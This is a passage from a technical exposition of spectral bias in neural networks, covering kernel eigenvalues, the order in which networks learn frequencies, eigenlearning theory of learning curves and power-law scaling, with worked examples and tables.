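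Adding bias terms supplies the missing odd frequencies. If the biases start at zero, they do not change which units are active, and the kernel becomes $\tfrac12(\cos\gamma+1)\,h(\gamma)$. The added 1 contributes the term $\tfrac12 h(\gamma)$, which contains the odd frequencies.

| Frequency | Eigenvalue without bias | Eigenvalue with bias | Learning time with bias (frequency 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
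| 0 | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.113 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0056 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.0077 | 0.0038 | 30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0020 | 56 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.00052 | 217 |
| 20 | 0.00026 | 0.00013 | 887 |

(The formulas in the 2019 paper give Fourier-series coefficients, which are twice these eigenvalues from frequency 1 upwards.)

With bias, the eigenvalues fall steadily as the frequency $k$ increases, and at high frequencies they approach $1/(2\pi^2k^2)$, so doubling the frequency makes learning take four times as long. Without bias, the order is irregular. The network learns frequency 1 before the constant, and it learns frequency 4 but never frequency 3.

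Basri and colleagues tested the quadratic law by training networks on one pure wave at a time and counting the epochs until the error fell to 5% of its starting value. The theory predicts that the number of epochs grows as the square of the frequency.

| Network and data | Measured exponent |
|---|---|
| Two layers, no bias, circle (even frequencies) | 2.15 |
| Two layers with bias, circle | 1.94 |
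| Five hidden layers, circle | 1.94 |
| Residual network, ten hidden layers, circle | 2.11 |

The deep networks were only 256 units wide and all their layers were trained, so the law holds well beyond the case the theory covers. With cross-entropy loss instead of squared loss, the exponent was 2.34. The lowest frequencies took somewhat longer to learn than predicted, which the paper attributes to the influence of the starting weights.

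### Spheres and binary inputs

The rotation argument also applies to inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Spherical harmonics, which are polynomials in the coordinates, replace the waves, and their degree $k$ corresponds to frequency. All harmonics of the same degree share one eigenvalue. Basri and colleagues found numerically that the eigenvalues of the two-layer kernel fall roughly as $1/k^d$ for inputs with $d$ coordinates, so learning time should grow as $k^3$ on an ordinary sphere. In their experiments with trained networks, the exponent was 2.74 for two layers without bias, 2.87 for two layers with bias, and 3.13 for a deep residual network.

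For inputs made of $d$ values that are each $+1$ or $-1$, the eigenfunctions are parity functions. The parity function of a set $S$ of coordinates is the product $\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$, which is $+1$ if an even number of those coordinates are negative and $-1$ otherwise. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, proved that these are eigenfunctions for every fully connected network in the infinite-width limit, if all binary inputs are equally likely. The reason is again a symmetry, since the kernel depends only on the inner product $x\cdot s$ of two such inputs. If we write $s$ as the coordinate-by-coordinate product of $x$ and another input $z$, then $x\cdot s$ is the sum of the entries of $z$, and $\chi_S(s)=\chi_S(x)\chi_S(z)$. So $\chi_S(x)$ factors out of the average over inputs and leaves a constant that depends only on the degree, which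 is the number of coordinates in $S$.

The majority vote of three binary inputs shows how a target splits:

$$\mathrm{maj}(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\tfrac12\,(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3).$$

The majority function on three $\pm1$ bits has three quarters of its mean square in degree 1 and one quarter in degree 3. If the degree-1 eigenvalue is much larger than the degree-3 eigenvalue, the network approaches $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3)$ early in training. This function already has the right sign on all eight inputs, so a classifier that uses only the sign makes no mistakes, even though the network has not yet learned the degree-3 part of the target.

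In high dimensions, the eigenvalues for different degrees are widely separated. Yang and Salman proved that for a fixed degree $k$, the eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to $1/d^k$ as $d$ grows, and about $d^k/k!$ eigenfunctions share it. The result is the same for binary inputs, inputs on a sphere and Gaussian inputs. Each extra degree therefore typically slows learning by a factor of order $d$. It also adds many more eigenfunctions. When $d = 576$, there are more than $5\times10^{11}$ eigenfunctions of degree 5, while ImageNet has about 15 million images. For image-sized inputs, this result is more useful than the $1/k^d$ law, which describes very high degrees that no realistic dataset has enough examples to reach.

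### Uneven sampling

Real data are rarely spread evenly, and then the waves are no longer eigenfunctions. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, worked out what replaces them on a circle, for the two-layer network with bias. They assumed that the density of the data, $p$, is constant within each of several regions, and showed that an eigenfunction $\phi$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies

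$$\phi''(\vartheta)=-\frac{p(\vartheta)}{\pi\lambda}\,\phi(\vartheta),$$

up to corrections that matter only at low frequencies. Within a region this is the equation of a wave with frequency $\sqrt{p/(\pi\lambda)}$. One eigenfunction thus oscillates at different rates in different places, and in a region with four times the data it oscillates twice as fast.

Solving the formula for the eigenvalue gives $p/(\pi k^2)$ for a wave of frequency $k$ in a region of density $p$, so the time to learn the wave is proportional to $k^2/p$. For the circle as a whole, Basri and colleagues proved that learning a wave of frequency $k$ takes on the order of $k^2/p^*$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, where $p^*$ is the lowest density anywhere on the circle. They tested the local version on a circle with three regions whose densities were in the ratio 1:2:4, and measured learning speeds in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89.

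They could not derive the eigenfunctions on a sphere, so they conjectured the corresponding law, $k^3/p^*$. Their experiments on the sphere support it less well. When one hemisphere had two, three or four times the density of the other, the network learned the target on the denser hemisphere 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99 times as fast. They attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of sampling a sphere evenly, which is plausible but untested.

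Uneven density complicates early stopping because no single stopping time suits both sparse and dense regions. A wave of frequency 3 in a sparse region takes as long to learn as a wave of frequency 12 where the data are sixteen times denser. If the signal is low-frequency and the noise is high-frequency, the network may fit noise in the dense region before it has learned the signal in the sparse one. In one example from the 2020 paper, the network needed 40 epochs to fit the low-frequency wave in the sparse half, and by then it had fitted most of the high-frequency wave in the dense half.

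The shape of the data affects learning, as does its density. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the inputs lie on a more complicated curve or surface in the input space. The network receives coordinates in that space, not the distance along the curve, and a function that varies quickly along a tightly coiled curve may vary slowly across the space around it.

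### What the architecture changes

**Activation function.** How fast the eigenvalues fall depends on how smooth the network's gradients are as functions of the input. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (Macià and Nakamura, 2026) studies a model with one input in which the ReLU thresholds are fixed at evenly spread positions and only the output weights and a linear term are trained. The second derivative of a ReLU is a spike at its threshold, so the second derivative of the model's output $f$ at any point is the weight of the unit whose threshold is there. Training the output weights therefore amounts to choosing $f''$.

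Their operator can be inverted by differentiating four times, twice to undo the map from residual to weights and twice to undo the map from weights to output. Its eigenfunctions therefore satisfy $\lambda\phi''''=\phi$, and a wave of frequency $\omega$ has eigenvalue $1/\omega^4$. Doubling the frequency makes learning sixteen times slower in this model, compared with four times in the network of Basri and colleagues. The difference comes from which parameters are trained. Changing an output weight adds a ramp to the function, whereas changing a first-layer weight or bias moves a threshold, so the gradient contains a sudden step, which has more high-frequency content than a ramp.

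The steep fall also means that smooth targets have stronger convergence guarantees than rough ones. Macià and Nakamura proved that the output converges to any target with finite mean square. The weights converge to their ideal values if the target has two derivatives with finite mean square. Every four further derivatives multiply the bound on the weight error after $n$ steps by $1/n$, provided the starting point is equally smooth.

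**Depth.** Basri and colleagues numerically computed the eigenvalues for fully connected ReLU networks of several depths. At each depth tested, the eigenvalues eventually decayed with frequency $k$ as $1/k^2$ on the circle and $1/k^3$ on the sphere. At moderate frequencies, the eigenvalues of deep networks fall more slowly, so deep networks should learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5, unlike shallow networks. Deep networks also have no missing odd frequencies, even without bias terms. With unevenly distributed data, the eigenfunctions of a ten-layer network had the same local frequencies as those of a two-layer network.

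On binary inputs, Yang and Salman measured each degree's share of the sum of all eigenvalues and used it as a rough guide to how easily a network learns functions of that degree. Adding layers raises the share of a high degree up to a point and then lowers it, so each degree has a best depth. Training every layer, rather than only the last, shifts some of the share from low degrees to high ones. Their experiments agreed with both predictions, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as well as on symmetric inputs, although the measure is a heuristic and does not come with a theorem about test error.

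**Convolution.** A convolutional network applies the same small filters at many positions, and this makes the location of the inputs matter. Take binary inputs arranged in a ring, filters that each see a window of three neighbours, one hidden layer, and separate output weights for each position. In the infinite-width limit, the NTK is a sum over windows of a kernel that compares only the contents of that window. The parity functions are still eigenfunctions, because a window that does not contain all of $S$ contributes nothing: the coordinates it misses average to zero. The eigenvalue of $\chi_S$ is therefore

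$$(\text{number of windows that contain } S)\times\mu_{|S|},$$

where $\mu_{|S|}$ is the eigenvalue of the single-window kernel for that degree. On a ring of ten inputs, the product of two neighbours lies in two windows, and the product of two inputs with one between them lies in one, so the network learns the first twice as fast. The product of two inputs further apart lies in no window, and this network cannot learn it at all. A fully connected network treats all three products alike. With convolution, then, a component's speed depends both on its degree and on how close together its inputs are. Further layers combine neighbouring windows and extend the reach.

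### Networks and data that break the order

In all these cases, apart from the gap in bias-free shallow networks, the eigenvalues fall as frequency rises, but they don't have to. Yang and Salman varied the depth and initial weight size of networks with a sigmoidal activation, which levels off at both ends. For this analysis they used the conjugate kernel, which is the inner product of the last hidden layer's values at two inputs and replaces the NTK when only the last layer trains. With enough depth and large enough weights, the preference for simple functions becomes arbitrarily weak. In the extreme case, a randomly initialised network behaves like white noise, with unrelated outputs at neighbouring inputs.

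If the kernel is nearly zero between any two different inputs, the kernel matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, for which every function is an eigenfunction with the same eigenvalue. The network therefore learns all frequencies at about the same speed. Losing the low-frequency bias entirely is no improvement, because the network then learns almost nothing about inputs outside the training set. A training step on one input barely changes the output at any other.

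Yang and Salman did prove that a weak form of the order always holds on binary inputs. If two components both have odd degree or both have even degree, the one with the higher degree cannot have the larger eigenvalue. The result doesn't extend to comparisons between odd and even degrees, because in a bias-free two-layer ReLU network, degree 3 has eigenvalue zero and degree 4 does not.

Changing the loss function can also change the order. Yu, Yang and Townsend (2022), in *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data*, replaced the squared loss with a Sobolev norm, which gives each frequency in the error its own weight, and showed that a suitable choice can strengthen, cancel or reverse the bias toward low frequencies. On the evenly sampled circle, if the loss multiplies the squared error at frequency $k$ by $(1+k^2)^s$, the network learns that frequency at rate $\lambda_k(1+k^2)^s$.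 For the two-layer network with bias and $s=1$, the rates at frequencies 1 and 10 are 0.23 and 0.05, a ratio of about 4, compared with 217 under the squared loss. For $s=2$ they are 0.45 and 5.3, so the network learns frequency 10 first. The kernel is the same in each case, but the order changes because it depends on the operator that training applies to the residual, which now includes the loss.

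Changing the inputs can do the same with an ordinary loss. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, studied networks in the limit of infinite width followed by infinite depth, with activations such as sine or tanh. The initial weights have the critical size at which signals neither shrink nor grow exponentially with depth. In this limit, the NTK becomes proportional to the correlation between the network's outputs at the start of training. For inputs of moderate size, that correlation is close to the correlation between the inputs, so the eigenvectors depend almost entirely on the data.

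This gave them a way to choose the order. They took a single number $x$ and converted it into a long list of values $\sin(wx+b)$, with random phases $b$ and with the frequencies $w$ drawn from a Gaussian distribution of mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The correlation between two such lists depends only on the distance between the original numbers, so waves are again the eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues

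$$\lambda(\omega)\propto e^{-(\omega-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}+e^{-(\omega+\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

With $\mu=0$, the largest eigenvalue is at frequency zero, and the network learns low frequencies first, as usual. With $\mu=10$ and $\sigma=2$, the largest is at frequency 10. The network then learns a wave of frequency 5 about 23 times more slowly than one of frequency 10, and the constant more than 100,000 times more slowly, so in practice it would never learn the target's average value. These predictions come from the eigenvalues of the limiting kernel and depend on the assumptions of that limit.

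A wave of frequency 10 in $x$ is now close to linear as a function of the long list, so the change in learning order could be due to the inputs alone, with the network's bias unchanged. The usual order, with low frequencies first, also depends on the inputs. We measure a target's frequency in coordinates that we choose, while the eigenvalues depend on the coordinates that the network receives, how densely the data fill them, and the architecture. Low frequencies come first when these factors give slow waves the largest eigenvalues, as they do for ordinary ReLU networks on evenly spread inputs. The more general rule is that components with larger eigenvalues are learned first, which holds for any fixed kernel, including kernels on data with no symmetry, where frequency may have no natural definition.

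## How many training examples each eigenfunction needs

The exponential law gives the time a component takes to learn when data are unlimited. When the sample is limited, we can also ask how much of each component the network recovers at inputs outside the sample if training runs to the end. Components with larger eigenvalues again come first, but for a different reason. On a limited sample, the fractions recovered across all eigenfunctions add up to a fixed total, so the fraction recovered for each one depends on the eigenvalues of all the others.

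The theory concerns kernel ridge regression, which covers fully trained, infinitely wide networks in the fixed-kernel regime as the penalty shrinks to zero.

### A fixed total to share

Suppose we fit a single eigenfunction $\phi_i$ from $n$ examples without label noise. The learned function contains some amount of $\phi_i$, between 0 and 1, and the learnability $\mathcal L_i$ is the average of this amount over random training sets. In *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) proved that without a penalty, the learnabilities of all the eigenfunctions add up to exactly $n$. This conservation law also holds before averaging, for every training set with an invertible kernel matrix. With a penalty, the total is smaller.

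Kernel regression without a penalty reproduces its training labels exactly. If we then fit the learned function as a new target on the same inputs, the labels are unchanged, so we get the same function back. The map from target to learned function is therefore a projection onto the $n$-dimensional space spanned by the functions $K(x,x_i)$. The trace of a projection equals the dimension of the space it projects onto, and here the trace is the sum of the amounts recovered, so that sum is $n$.

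The example with four training points on the circle illustrates the law. Its kernel has five eigenfunctions with nonzero eigenvalues over the full circle. Kernel regression on the four points recovers the first four eigenfunctions completely and none of the fifth, $\sin2\vartheta$, so the amounts recovered add up to 4.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues also checked the law on trained networks. They took ten points on a circle and used each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target. The amounts recovered added up to $n$ exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks. The law implies that no kernel can do well on every target. Raising one eigenvalue improves the learnability of its eigenfunction but cannot improve that of any other.

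### The threshold

For a given training set, let $\boldsymbol\phi_i$ be the list of values of $\phi_i$ at the training inputs, and let $\mathbf K_{-i}$ be the kernel matrix without component $i$. A standard formula for matrix inverses shows that, without a penalty, the amount of $\phi_i$ recovered is exactly

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa_i},\qquad \kappa_i=\frac{1}{\boldsymbol\phi_i^\top\mathbf K_{-i}^{-1}\boldsymbol\phi_i}.$$

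So far $\kappa_i$ depends on the sample and on the eigenfunction. The approximation comes next: we replace the eigenfunctions' values at the training inputs with independent Gaussian random numbers. If many components contribute, $\kappa_i$ then hardly varies from one training set to another, and adding or removing one component hardly changes it. All the eigenfunctions therefore have nearly the same threshold $\kappa$, and the conservation law determines its value. With a penalty $\delta$, measured on the same scale as the operator's eigenvalues, the result is

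$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}+\frac{n\delta}{\kappa}=n,\qquad \mathcal L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}.$$

Kernel regression recovers nearly all of a component whose eigenvalue is far above $\kappa$, half of one whose eigenvalue equals $\kappa$, and almost nothing of one far below it. We can rearrange the first equation as

$$\kappa=\delta+\frac1n\sum_i\lambda_i(1-\mathcal L_i).$$

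The threshold is the sum of the penalty $\delta$ and the unlearned part of the eigenvalues, divided by the number of examples. Many small eigenvalues together therefore act like a penalty even when $\delta=0$.

Several groups derived equivalent equations by different routes. Sollich obtained them in 2001, in *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models*, by following how the error changes as examples arrive one at a time. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan used the replica method from statistical physics in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020), and Jacot and colleagues used random matrix theory the same year.

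As an example, take 10 eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 with eigenvalue 0.001, and fit 20 examples without a penalty. The threshold satisfies

$$\frac{10}{1+\kappa}+\frac{1000\times0.001}{0.001+\kappa}=20,$$

so $\kappa\approx0.091$. The learnabilities are $1/1.091$, or about 92%, and $0.001/0.092$, or about 1.1%. There are twice as many examples as large components, yet the large components are not fully learned. They take up 9.2 of the 20 units of learnability, while the thousand small ones take up 10.8 between them.

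Each extra example raises the learnability of component $i$ in proportion to $\mathcal L_i(1-\mathcal L_i)$, so half-learned components gain most. Here the ten large components are almost fully learned, so they get only about 7% of the next unit of learnability, and the rest is spread over the small components.

### From learnability to test error

If each label has noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error on new, equally noisy labels is

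$$E=\underbrace{\frac{n}{n-\sum_i\mathcal L_i^2}}_{\text{overfitting factor}}\Big[\sum_i(1-\mathcal L_i)^2c_i^2+\sigma^2\Big].$$

Subtracting $\sigma^2$ gives the error against the clean target.

The sum in the brackets measures what the learner misses on average, since the average learned coefficient is $\mathcal L_ic_i$, which falls short of $c_i$ by $(1-\mathcal L_i)c_i$. The overfitting factor comes from variation between training sets. Components that the learner cannot recover still affect the training labels, and the learner fits their effect with components that it can recover. This gives each learned coefficient a variance of $E\mathcal L_i^2/n$. $E$ equals the bracket plus the sum of these variances, and solving for $E$ gives the factor. Label noise has the same effect as a part of the target with zero learnability.

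The table shows the formula's predictions for the example, with no noise and no penalty. The target is a single eigenfunction with coefficient 1, so predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1.

| Examples | Learnability (eigenvalue 1) | Learnability (eigenvalue 0.001) | Overfitting factor | Error if the target has eigenvalue 1 | Error if the target has eigenvalue 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
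| 5 | 43% | 0.07% | 1.6 | 0.52 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.3% | 2.1 | 0.16 | 2.13 |
| 20 | 92% | 1.1% | 1.7 | 0.012 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 99% | 9% | 1.2 | 0.0001 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 99.9% | 49% | 2.0 | below 0.0001 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | above 99.9% | 99% | 101 | below 0.0001 | 0.01 |

If the target lies in a small component, ten examples give a higher error than none, because the learner fits the labels with the large components. Simon, Dickens and colleagues showed that, without a penalty, the error rises from the first example whenever the target's eigenvalue is below $\sum_j\lambda_j^2/(2\sum_j\lambda_j)$, which is 0.45 here.

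The overfitting factor peaks when the number of examples nearly matches the number of components above a sharp drop in the eigenvalues, which here happens near 10 and 1,000 examples. At 1,000 examples, label noise with a variance of only 0.01 would raise the error to about 1. This peak in test error is a form of double descent, in which the error falls, rises and falls again. A penalty with $\delta=0.001$ removes the peak by lowering the factor at 1,000 examples from 101 to 1.2, but it also lowers the learnability of the small components from 99% to 38%.

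The same theory predicts that training error is $(\delta/\kappa)^2$ times test error. We can estimate $\kappa$ from the training inputs alone, as 1 divided by the trace of $(\mathbf K+n\delta\mathbf I)^{-1}$, where $\mathbf I$ is the identity matrix. Dividing training error by $(\delta/\kappa)^2$ then gives an estimate of test error that doesn't require the eigenfunctions. This method has been known since the 1970s as generalized cross-validation. In *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) proved that the estimate is accurate under conditions on the eigenfunctions described below, even as the penalty shrinks to zero.

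### When data are the limit and when time is

In practice both the sample and the training time are limited, and stopping at time $t$ acts roughly like a penalty $\delta=1/t$. Let $\kappa_0$ be the threshold without a penalty. Simon, Dickens and colleagues found two regimes for eigenvalues that follow a power law:

- If training stops well before $1/\kappa_0$, the threshold is close to $1/t$. More examples hardly change the test error at that stopping time.
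- If training continues well past $1/\kappa_0$, the threshold stays close to $\kappa_0$. More training hardly changes the test error.

They used this to explain the "deep bootstrap", which Nakkiran and colleagues observed in 2020. When networks train on samples of different sizes, their test-error curves overlap early on, and each curve separates from the others only when its network has nearly fitted its sample. Kernel regression on MNIST digits reproduced the pattern, with the split close to $1/\kappa_0$. The curves of a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs had the same shape, which supports the explanation but does not establish that the network's kernel stayed fixed.

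### Why targets of equal size need different amounts of data

The overfitting factor depends on the kernel and the number of examples, but not on the target. Without noise, the target matters only through the way its mean square divides among the eigenfunctions. Canatar and colleagues measured this with the cumulative power

$$C(k)=\frac{\sum_{i\le k}c_i^2}{\sum_i c_i^2},$$

the share of the target that lies in the top $k$ eigenfunctions. They call a target with a fast-rising $C(k)$ well aligned with the kernel. If $C(k)$ for one target is at least as high as for another at every $k$, its error relative to its size is no higher at any number of examples. The reason is that $(1-\mathcal L_i)^2$ grows as the eigenvalue falls, so moving part of a target to larger eigenvalues can only reduce the sum. If the two curves cross, the better target may depend on the sample size.

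In the example with 1,010 eigenfunctions, suppose two targets have mean square 1 and are learned with the same kernel and inputs. The first has 90% of its mean square in the large components and 10% in the small ones, and the second has the reverse. The formula predicts that halving the error takes 7 examples for the first target and about 470 for the second.

Canatar and colleagues illustrated alignment with handwritten digits and the NTK of a two-layer network. Telling 0s from 1s took fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two pairs, but the cumulative power rose faster for 0s and 1s. The theorem does not strictly cover this comparison, because the two pairs have different input distributions, but it suggests that the difference in the number of examples needed comes mainly from the coefficients. Calculating the coefficients requires labels, so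 measuring alignment requires a labelled sample as well as the kernel.

### Why degree $\ell$ needs about $d^\ell$ examples

For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the number of examples needed to learn a target depends mainly on its degree. The $N_\ell\approx d^\ell/\ell!$ spherical harmonics of degree $\ell$ have the same eigenvalue $\lambda_\ell$ and, by symmetry, the same learnability $\mathcal L$.

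The conservation law gives a lower limit on the number of examples needed. The harmonics of degree $\ell$ have a total learnability of $N_\ell\mathcal L$, which cannot exceed $n$, so recovering half of each one takes at least $N_\ell/2$ examples. This step does not use the Gaussian approximation.

The threshold equation shows that a constant multiple of $N_\ell$ is enough. The eigenvalues add up to $K(x,x)$, so without a penalty $\kappa$ is at most $K(x,x)/n$. It falls below $\lambda_\ell$ once

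$$n>\frac{K(x,x)}{\lambda_\ell}=N_\ell\,\frac{K(x,x)}{N_\ell\lambda_\ell}.$$

The last fraction is the sum of all the kernel's eigenvalues divided by the sum of those for degree $\ell$. For common kernels, including the NTK of a fully connected network, this fraction stays roughly constant as $d$ grows, as long as degree $\ell$ has a nonzero eigenvalue. The number of examples needed is therefore of order $d^\ell$. With $d=100$, there are 100 harmonics of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 and 171,600 of degree 3.

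Learning thus happens in stages as the sample grows. When $n$ is comparable to $N_\ell$, kernel regression has recovered the lower degrees and barely learned the higher ones. The eigenvalues of the higher degrees act as a penalty, and the target's higher-degree part acts as noise. In high dimensions, the error falls in steps with plateaus between them, and each step can have its own overfitting peak. Sollich derived these stages for binary inputs, where they become exact as $d$ grows. With only ten binary inputs, his simulations showed up to three peaks and agreed closely with the predicted curves.

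The number of examples needed grows exponentially with $d$ for the parity of all $d$ bits, which has degree $d$. For odd $d$, this parity has the smallest eigenvalue of the $2^{d-1}$ parity functions of odd degree, by the ordering that Yang and Salman proved. With $n$ examples, its learnability is therefore at most $n/2^{d-1}$. Simon, Dickens and colleagues concluded from this that the error is at least $(1-n/2^{d-1})^2$ for any rotation-invariant kernel, meaning one that depends only on the lengths and inner product of its two inputs. With 21 bits and 100,000 examples, the error is at least 82% of its starting value.

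### Power-law loss curves

Sharp stages occur when eigenvalues come in large, widely separated groups. If they fall smoothly instead, the loss can follow a power law. Number the eigenfunctions from the largest eigenvalue down, and suppose that

$$\lambda_k\propto k^{-b},\qquad c_k^2\propto k^{-a},\qquad a>1,\; b>1.$$

The conditions on $a$ and $b$ keep the target's mean square and the sum of the eigenvalues finite.

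**Loss over time.** With unlimited data, by time $t$ the network has learned the components with $\lambda_kt>1$, which are the first $t^{1/b}$ or so. The loss is roughly what remains:

$$\sum_{k>t^{1/b}}k^{-a}\;\propto\;t^{-(a-1)/b}.$$

**Loss over sample size.** When training runs to the end without noise or a penalty, the sum of learnabilities is roughly the number of eigenvalues above $\kappa$, which is of order $\kappa^{-1/b}$. Setting it equal to $n$ gives $\kappa\propto n^{-b}$, so kernel regression learns roughly the first $n$ components. The remaining loss is

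$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-a}\;\propto\;n^{-(a-1)}.$$

This requires $a<2b+1$. If the coefficients fall faster, most of the loss comes from the small errors left in the learned components, and it falls only as $n^{-2b}$.

For example, on the circle, the eigenvalues of the two-layer ReLU network with bias fall as $1/k^2$, and so do the squared coefficients of a target that jumps between two values. Here $a=b=2$, so the predicted loss falls as $t^{-1/2}$ with training time and as $1/n$ with the number of examples. Halving the loss takes four times the training time or twice as many examples. With a fixed sample, the loss stops following the power law in time and levels off when $t$ is of order $n^b$.

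With label noise, the error stops following the power law in $n$. For these eigenvalues the overfitting factor approaches $b$, so without a penalty the error against the clean target never falls below $(b-1)\sigma^2$. A penalty matched to the noise lets the error keep falling, but more slowly. For targets with $a=b$, Sollich found that the error falls as $n^{-(b-1)}$ while it is well above the noise level, and as $n^{-(b-1)/b}$ later.

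These results may explain why a large network's test loss often falls as a power of its training time, data or size, a pattern known as a neural scaling law. *A Generalized Spectral Framework to Expain Neural Scaling and Compression Dynamics* (Zhang, 2025) extends the argument about time to other training dynamics by replacing $\lambda t$ in the exponential law with a more general function. If that function behaves like $\lambda^mt^p$ for small eigenvalues and long times, the loss falls as $t^{-(a-1)p/(bm)}$. A fixed kernel has $m=p=1$. For networks whose kernel changes during training, Zhang takes $p$ from earlier work by Bordelon and Pehlevan, in which $p$ can exceed 1 for hard targets, making the loss fall faster.

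The main weakness of this explanation is that it assumes a power law to derive one. Testing it on a real network requires measuring $a$ and $b$ separately and comparing the predicted exponent with the observed one. Eigenvalues and coefficients need not follow power laws. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) applied the learning-curve equations to a task in which the model must infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They found distinct stages, with higher-degree components appearing as the sample grew.

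### When the Gaussian approximation holds

The learning-curve equations treat the values $\phi_1(x),\phi_2(x),\dots$ at a random input as independent Gaussian variables. This is not exactly true in any of the examples. A parity function takes only the values $+1$ and $-1$, and the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine $x_1x_2$. On the circle, $\cos\vartheta$ and $\sin\vartheta$ determine every other eigenfunction. The assumption is false even for Gaussian inputs, because a polynomial of a Gaussian variable is generally not Gaussian. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) uses the equations to predict learning curves on image datasets, and treats Gaussian data and Gaussian eigenfunctions as separate assumptions.

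The equations can still be accurate, because they need only certain averages over the sample to behave as they would for Gaussian variables. Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved the test-error formula without assuming Gaussian or independent eigenfunctions. They divide the eigenfunctions into a top group and the rest, and their main conditions are these:

- Combinations of the top eigenfunctions rarely take extreme values, and sums of products of these eigenfunctions stay close to their averages.
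- The remaining eigenfunctions together contribute almost a multiple of the identity to the kernel matrix, so that they act as a penalty.

They verified these conditions for kernels that depend only on the inner product of inputs spread evenly over a sphere. If $\ell$ is the whole number closest to $\log n/\log d$, the relative error of the formula is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^{\ell-1}}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{n}{d^{\ell+1}}},$$

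up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case this is of order $d^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 for $d=10{,}000$ but 0.45 for $d=24$. The guarantee is therefore weak in moderate dimensions. In practice the formula did much better: in their simulations with $d=24$, it closely matched the average error for samples of 2 to 20,000 examples, including several peaks.

For many other cases the evidence is only empirical. In experiments by Canatar and colleagues, and by Misiakiewicz and Saeed, the equations matched kernel regression on MNIST, although nobody has verified that such data meet the conditions of the proof. Simon, Dickens and colleagues also found good agreement for trained networks, mostly 500 units wide. It is still unclear why the approximation works so widely.

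A small example shows how it can fail. Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs, and the kernel is 1 between an input and itself and 0 otherwise. All 100 eigenvalues equal 0.01, so the equations predict that 100 examples recover the target completely. But a random sample of 100 examples includes repeats and covers only about 63 different inputs. The sample gives no information about the others, so the average learnability is about 63%. One valid choice of eigenfunctions here is far from Gaussian, since each function has the value 10 at a single input and 0 at the other 99. *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*, by Sollich and Halees, uses an exactly solvable case to show that any prediction based on the eigenvalues alone has limited accuracy in principle.

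The equations can also fail when inputs are low-dimensional. *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2022) examines a target equal to the sign of the first coordinate $x_1$, with data whose density falls as $|x_1|^\chi$ near the boundary $x_1=0$, for some $\chi>0$. It uses the Laplace kernel, which decays exponentially with distance. The equations hold when the penalty is well above a crossover of order $n^{-1/(d+\chi)}$, but not when it is well below. Without a penalty, they give the correct exponent for the learning curve only in the limit of high dimension. The one-dimensional case suggests why. In one dimension, the unpenalised prediction between two neighbouring training points depends only on those two points, so the error depends on individual gaps in the sample, which the equations average over.

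## Eigenfunctions on real image data

On circles, spheres and binary inputs, symmetry determines the eigenfunctions. Photographs have no such exact symmetry, and Simon and colleagues write that real data distributions have "defied simple characterization". Researchers have therefore usually computed the eigenvectors of a kernel matrix from a large sample of images. This gives numerical values but no formula, and the computation must be repeated for every new kernel. When Karkada and colleagues did this with 25,000 images, the learning curves they derived became less accurate as the number of training examples approached 25,000.

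They proposed a formula to replace the computation. Its inputs are the variances of the data and a short description of the kernel. It applies to rotation-invariant kernels, which include the NTKs of infinitely wide, fully connected networks.

### The Hermite eigenstructure ansatz

The data covariance is the matrix of variances and covariances of the pixel values. Its eigenvectors are the principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation in the images, ordered from largest variance to smallest. In photographs, the first components are broad patterns such as overall brightness, and the last are fine detail. Let $\gamma_i$ be the variance along component $i$, and let $z_i$ be an image's coordinate along it, measured from the average image and divided by $\sqrt{\gamma_i}$ so that $z_i$ has variance 1.

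The eigenfunctions in the formula are products of Hermite polynomials, one for each component. The first few are

$$h_0(z)=1,\quad h_1(z)=z,\quad h_2(z)=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\quad h_3(z)=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6}.$$

The kernel contributes one number for each degree. If all inputs have the same length, a rotation-invariant kernel depends only on their inner product, so we can expand it as

$$K(x,x')=\sum_{\ell\ge0}\frac{c_\ell}{\ell!}\,(x\cdot x')^\ell.$$

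Real images differ in length, so Karkada and colleagues calculate the degree coefficients $c_\ell$ at the root-mean-square length. Their Hermite eigenstructure ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution) is that the kernel's eigenfunctions and eigenvalues are close to

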